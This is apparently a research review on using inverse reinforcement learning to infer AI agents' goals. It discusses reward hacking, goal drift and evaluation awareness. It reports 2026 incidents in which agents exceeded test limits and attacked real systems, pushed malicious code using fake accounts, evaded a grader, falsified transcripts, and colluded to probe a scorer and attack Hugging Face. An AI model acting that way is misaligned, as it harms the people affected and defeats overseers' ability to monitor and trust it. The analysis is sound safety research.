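In early work of this kind, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) took language models that reinforcement learning had made less toxic and looked for a reward that separated the models' text from the alternatives as widely as possible. The best of these rewards agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases. This is encouraging if the aim is to recover what the designers wanted, but it is weaker evidence of what the models had learned, because a model that only avoided a list of rude words would also agree with people much of the time.

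More recent work looks directly for such gaps. *IR³* (2026) uses a contrastive form of IRL to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward in a way its designers didn't intend. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) borrows a psychological model of polite speech, in which a speaker weighs being informative against being kind. The weights on these two aims shifted most early in training, and the choice of original model had a more lasting effect than the choice of feedback data.

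*rePIRL* (2026) infers rewards for the steps of a reasoning problem from expert solutions, and trains a policy alongside the reward. It makes this policy soft-optimal because always taking the action that looks best could cause a language model's output to degenerate. Soft-optimality is an engineering choice about the learner, so it isn't evidence of how the expert chose actions.

The rewards for single steps are also ambiguous. Every partial text is a separate state, so potential shaping can move reward freely from one step to another. If a solution has three steps and a total reward of 1, the expert's behaviour fits rewards of 0, 0 and 1 as well as it fits 1, 0 and 0. This does no harm when training a better model, but an observer shouldn't conclude that the expert valued a particular step.

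### Running the same agent again

An observer can save an AI agent's full context just before a decision, start 1,000 copies from that point, and count how often they choose each action. If 800 choose the same action, its probability is about 80%, with a typical error of 1.3 percentage points. An observer could not repeat a single moment this way with a mouse. Even an observer who can read the model's token probabilities usually needs to sample, because many different lines of reasoning can lead to the same action.

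Reruns also show how misleading a single run can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking challenge on a simulated network but left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. An observer who saw only one run would most likely have seen nothing wrong. Based on all 43 independent runs, the estimated rate is between about 11% and 35%.

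In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went further and built simulated versions of the challenge so they could change the situation as well as repeat it. Amin and Singh had this kind of experiment in mind, and it is much easier to do with software.

However, a replica is useful only if the agent treats it like the original. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved them, or they may have realised that someone was evaluating them. If they realised this, their goals could be unchanged and only their beliefs about the situation would differ. More copies wouldn't help, because the same suspicion would arise in every one.

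A copy must also include everything that affects the agent's behaviour. For a short task, this may be just the text so far and a few files. After months of work, an agent may have stored notes, open accounts and unfinished dealings with people and other agents. An observer can copy the notes but can't return the people to their earlier state. The agent is then more like a single animal with its own history, and fresh copies of the underlying model can't replace it.

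### Drifting from the assigned goal

Researchers have also measured whether agents keep to a goal during a long task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when the environment contains competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end. The baseline accounts for behaviour that serves a competing goal but would have happened anyway. If an agent puts 30% of its money into certain shares under pressure and 25% without it, only the extra 5 percentage points count as drift.

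They followed agents through more than 100,000 tokens of text, about the length of a novel. All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when the environment pressured them to change course.

Newer agents do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a simulated stock market, and recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. This could matter wherever one agent hands work to another.

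The agent's goal may not have changed in these tests. The model's parameters stayed the same, so the same text would always have produced the same next-token probabilities. If the observer's state includes the whole text, a single constant reward could describe the agent before and after it drifted, just as a constant reward can describe a mouse once the state includes its thirst. But Keramati and Gutkin have a rule for how thirst affects reward, and nobody has a comparable rule for how 100,000 tokens of text affect an agent's aims.

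The agents that inherited drift may also have changed their beliefs, since an agent might reasonably take the earlier trades as evidence of what its employer wanted. Telling the agent that the previous trader had made mistakes would help to show which explanation is right. If it had misread its instructions, it should then go back to maximising profit, but if it was only continuing a pattern, it might carry on.

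### What agents write and what they compute

Most capable agents reason in writing before they act, so an observer can read their reasoning as well as watch their behavior, which isn't possible with a mouse. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists the potential to be transparent through language as one attraction of studying these models. So far, reading agents' reasoning has worked fairly well for detecting misconduct. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs, but argues that observers should treat all of it as untrusted, since an agent that can tamper with the records can hide what it did.

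Written reasoning can mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. In four incidents in 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. Anthropic says the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Its first diagnosis, in July, relied on what the models had written about their beliefs. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company revised this diagnosis in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts, questioning the models outside the original context and analysing their internal activity. The new diagnosis included recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even if that could cause harm. Anthropic also accepted that it shouldn't have made strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

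Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in their replicas of the AISI challenge. Mythos 5 often reasoned, using invalid arguments, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent behavior.

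This matters for inferring goals because an agent's actions depend on both its reward and its beliefs. Mythos 5's attacks would reveal little about how much it cared about harming people if it truly believed that its targets were simulated, but much more if that belief was an excuse. Its direct answers suggest that it was an excuse, although a model may reason differently when answering a question than in the middle of a task.

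Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. Anthropic reports that its analyses of Mythos 5 indicate that when the model takes reckless actions, it is aware that they are transgressive. Activations sometimes show things that are missing from the text. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which an earlier model reasoned internally about how to avoid detection by the program grading it, but wrote none of this reasoning down.

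But an activation is easier to connect with a topic than with a goal. A pattern that researchers label "concealment" might be active because the model intends to hide something, or because it has noticed that hiding something is possible. A stronger test would be to suppress the pattern and see whether the agent behaves differently. A model can also be aware that it is doing something wrong without that being its goal. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* recounts that Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the earlier model had been trying to complete its users' tasks by unwanted means, and had no hidden goals of its own.

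### Answers or scores?

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to infer the motives of AI agents from a real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

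Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. In an estimated 30–40% of the programs, the flaw didn't allow the agent to get the flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

The best evidence about the agents' motive is that they kept working after they had the answers. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), after four hours the agents had a general method for producing the flag for any task. An agent that wanted only answers could have submitted its flag and stopped, but the group carried on for days and then attacked Hugging Face. As in a devaluation test, their persistence suggests that something other than the answers kept them working, but it doesn't show what that was.

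The agents were still not confident that the flag would count. They had concluded from a paper describing the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up this check. An observer who knew only how the test really worked would have struggled to explain the agents' behaviour, but the agents discussed the supposed check at length in their messages and reasoning.

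Their other projects support the same conclusion. For more than a day before the attack, the agents spent most of their joint effort making illegitimate flags look legitimate, and the attack grew out of that work. Several agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer help the senders. The agents also became less interested in Hugging Face once the attack had revealed little about the scorer. This drop in interest is weaker evidence, because many runs, including those of all the main coordinators, ended at about the same time.

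The investigators also had AI analysts classify the reasons that agents gave for joining. They looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
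| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts hardly separate the two motives, since at least 86 agents must have expressed both. When the analysts had to pick a main motive, they chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of agents, and obtaining solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say the distinction is often ambiguous, because an agent might want other agents' transcripts to see how the test had scored them. The conclusion therefore depends more on what the agents already had and believed than on how their motives were classified.

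Both motives also serve the larger goal of passing the test. An agent with this goal would want answers if it believed the scorer checked only the flag, but would want to know about the scorer if it believed the scorer also checked how it got the flag. The investigators were therefore partly separating two beliefs about the test, and a reward for passing would fit either.

#### Sacrifice for the group

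Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest, which a reward for passing one's own test doesn't explain. But many of them had already seen their flag and thought they would fail anyway, so the sacrifice required very little concern for others. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. The agent would lose 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain one, so it would need to value another agent's success only a fiftieth as much as its own. One researcher also noted that the agents had received some training in collaboration, so they may just have been following requests.

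#### Problems with the evidence

IRL normally assumes that the record of an agent's actions is accurate. In this incident, at least 96 transcripts contained false records because agents had been testing ways to make one command look like another. The cases investigators found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. The agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it. Their reasoning may therefore be a better guide to their goals here than their recorded actions.

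The AI analysts were another weakness, because most of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reviewing. The investigators had no time to check the classification of motives carefully. The scope of their work did not include how training had produced the motives, although The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate this after serious incidents.

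### Does an AI agent have a reward function?

The formal methods of IRL make assumptions that fit AI agents unevenly:

| Assumption | Model answering a prompt | Agent using tools among other agents |
|---|---|---|
| The observer knows the transition probabilities | Holds | Fails |
| The state space is small | Fails | Fails |
| Choices are soft-optimal | Holds for some reward | Holds for some reward |

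When an agent only writes text, the transition probabilities are known exactly, because each action only adds a token to the text. When it uses tools, an action may have effects that neither the observer nor the agent can predict. The agents in OpenAI's test repeatedly made wrong predictions about when their computers would reset.

The mouse's maze had 127 places, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different texts of just ten tokens, and the agents' transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. No observer could give each possible text its own reward, so any workable method has to describe texts by a limited set of features, and it may leave out the feature that the agent's reward depends on.

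Soft-optimality seems to fit best, because a language model chooses tokens at random with probabilities of exactly this exponential form. This fit is no evidence that the model is pursuing anything, because Cao and colleagues showed that any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Developers can make the model's choices more or less random by adjusting a setting called temperature. An observer learns nothing new from this, because the new token probabilities can be calculated from the old ones.

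Ascribing a reward to an agent is useful because it can connect actions that otherwise seem unrelated. For example, OpenAI's agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack, disguise their records and study the scorer. The goal of passing the test links all three actions, which a table of habits would list separately, and suggests what the agents might try next if one of these attempts failed.

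There is also a good deal of evidence against it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and that many took up whatever work the group was doing without much thought. One agent's reasoning was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents that inherited drift in the stock market may similarly have been following a precedent. About 95% of the attackers ran on a single model, yet their main motives differed and at least one agent refused to take part. If there is a reward function, it belongs to an agent given a particular text, not to the model as a whole. A reward that could depend on every detail of that text would fit anything the agent did, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards also applies.

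Rerunning agents in altered conditions can test whether a proposed reward predicts their behaviour better than a copy of the old policy does. For OpenAI's agents, one test would be to convince new copies that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted to pass would submit the flag and stop. Agents that were following the group would probably continue, and so would any that had come to want information about the scorer for its own sake. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers can't either, because the company deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.
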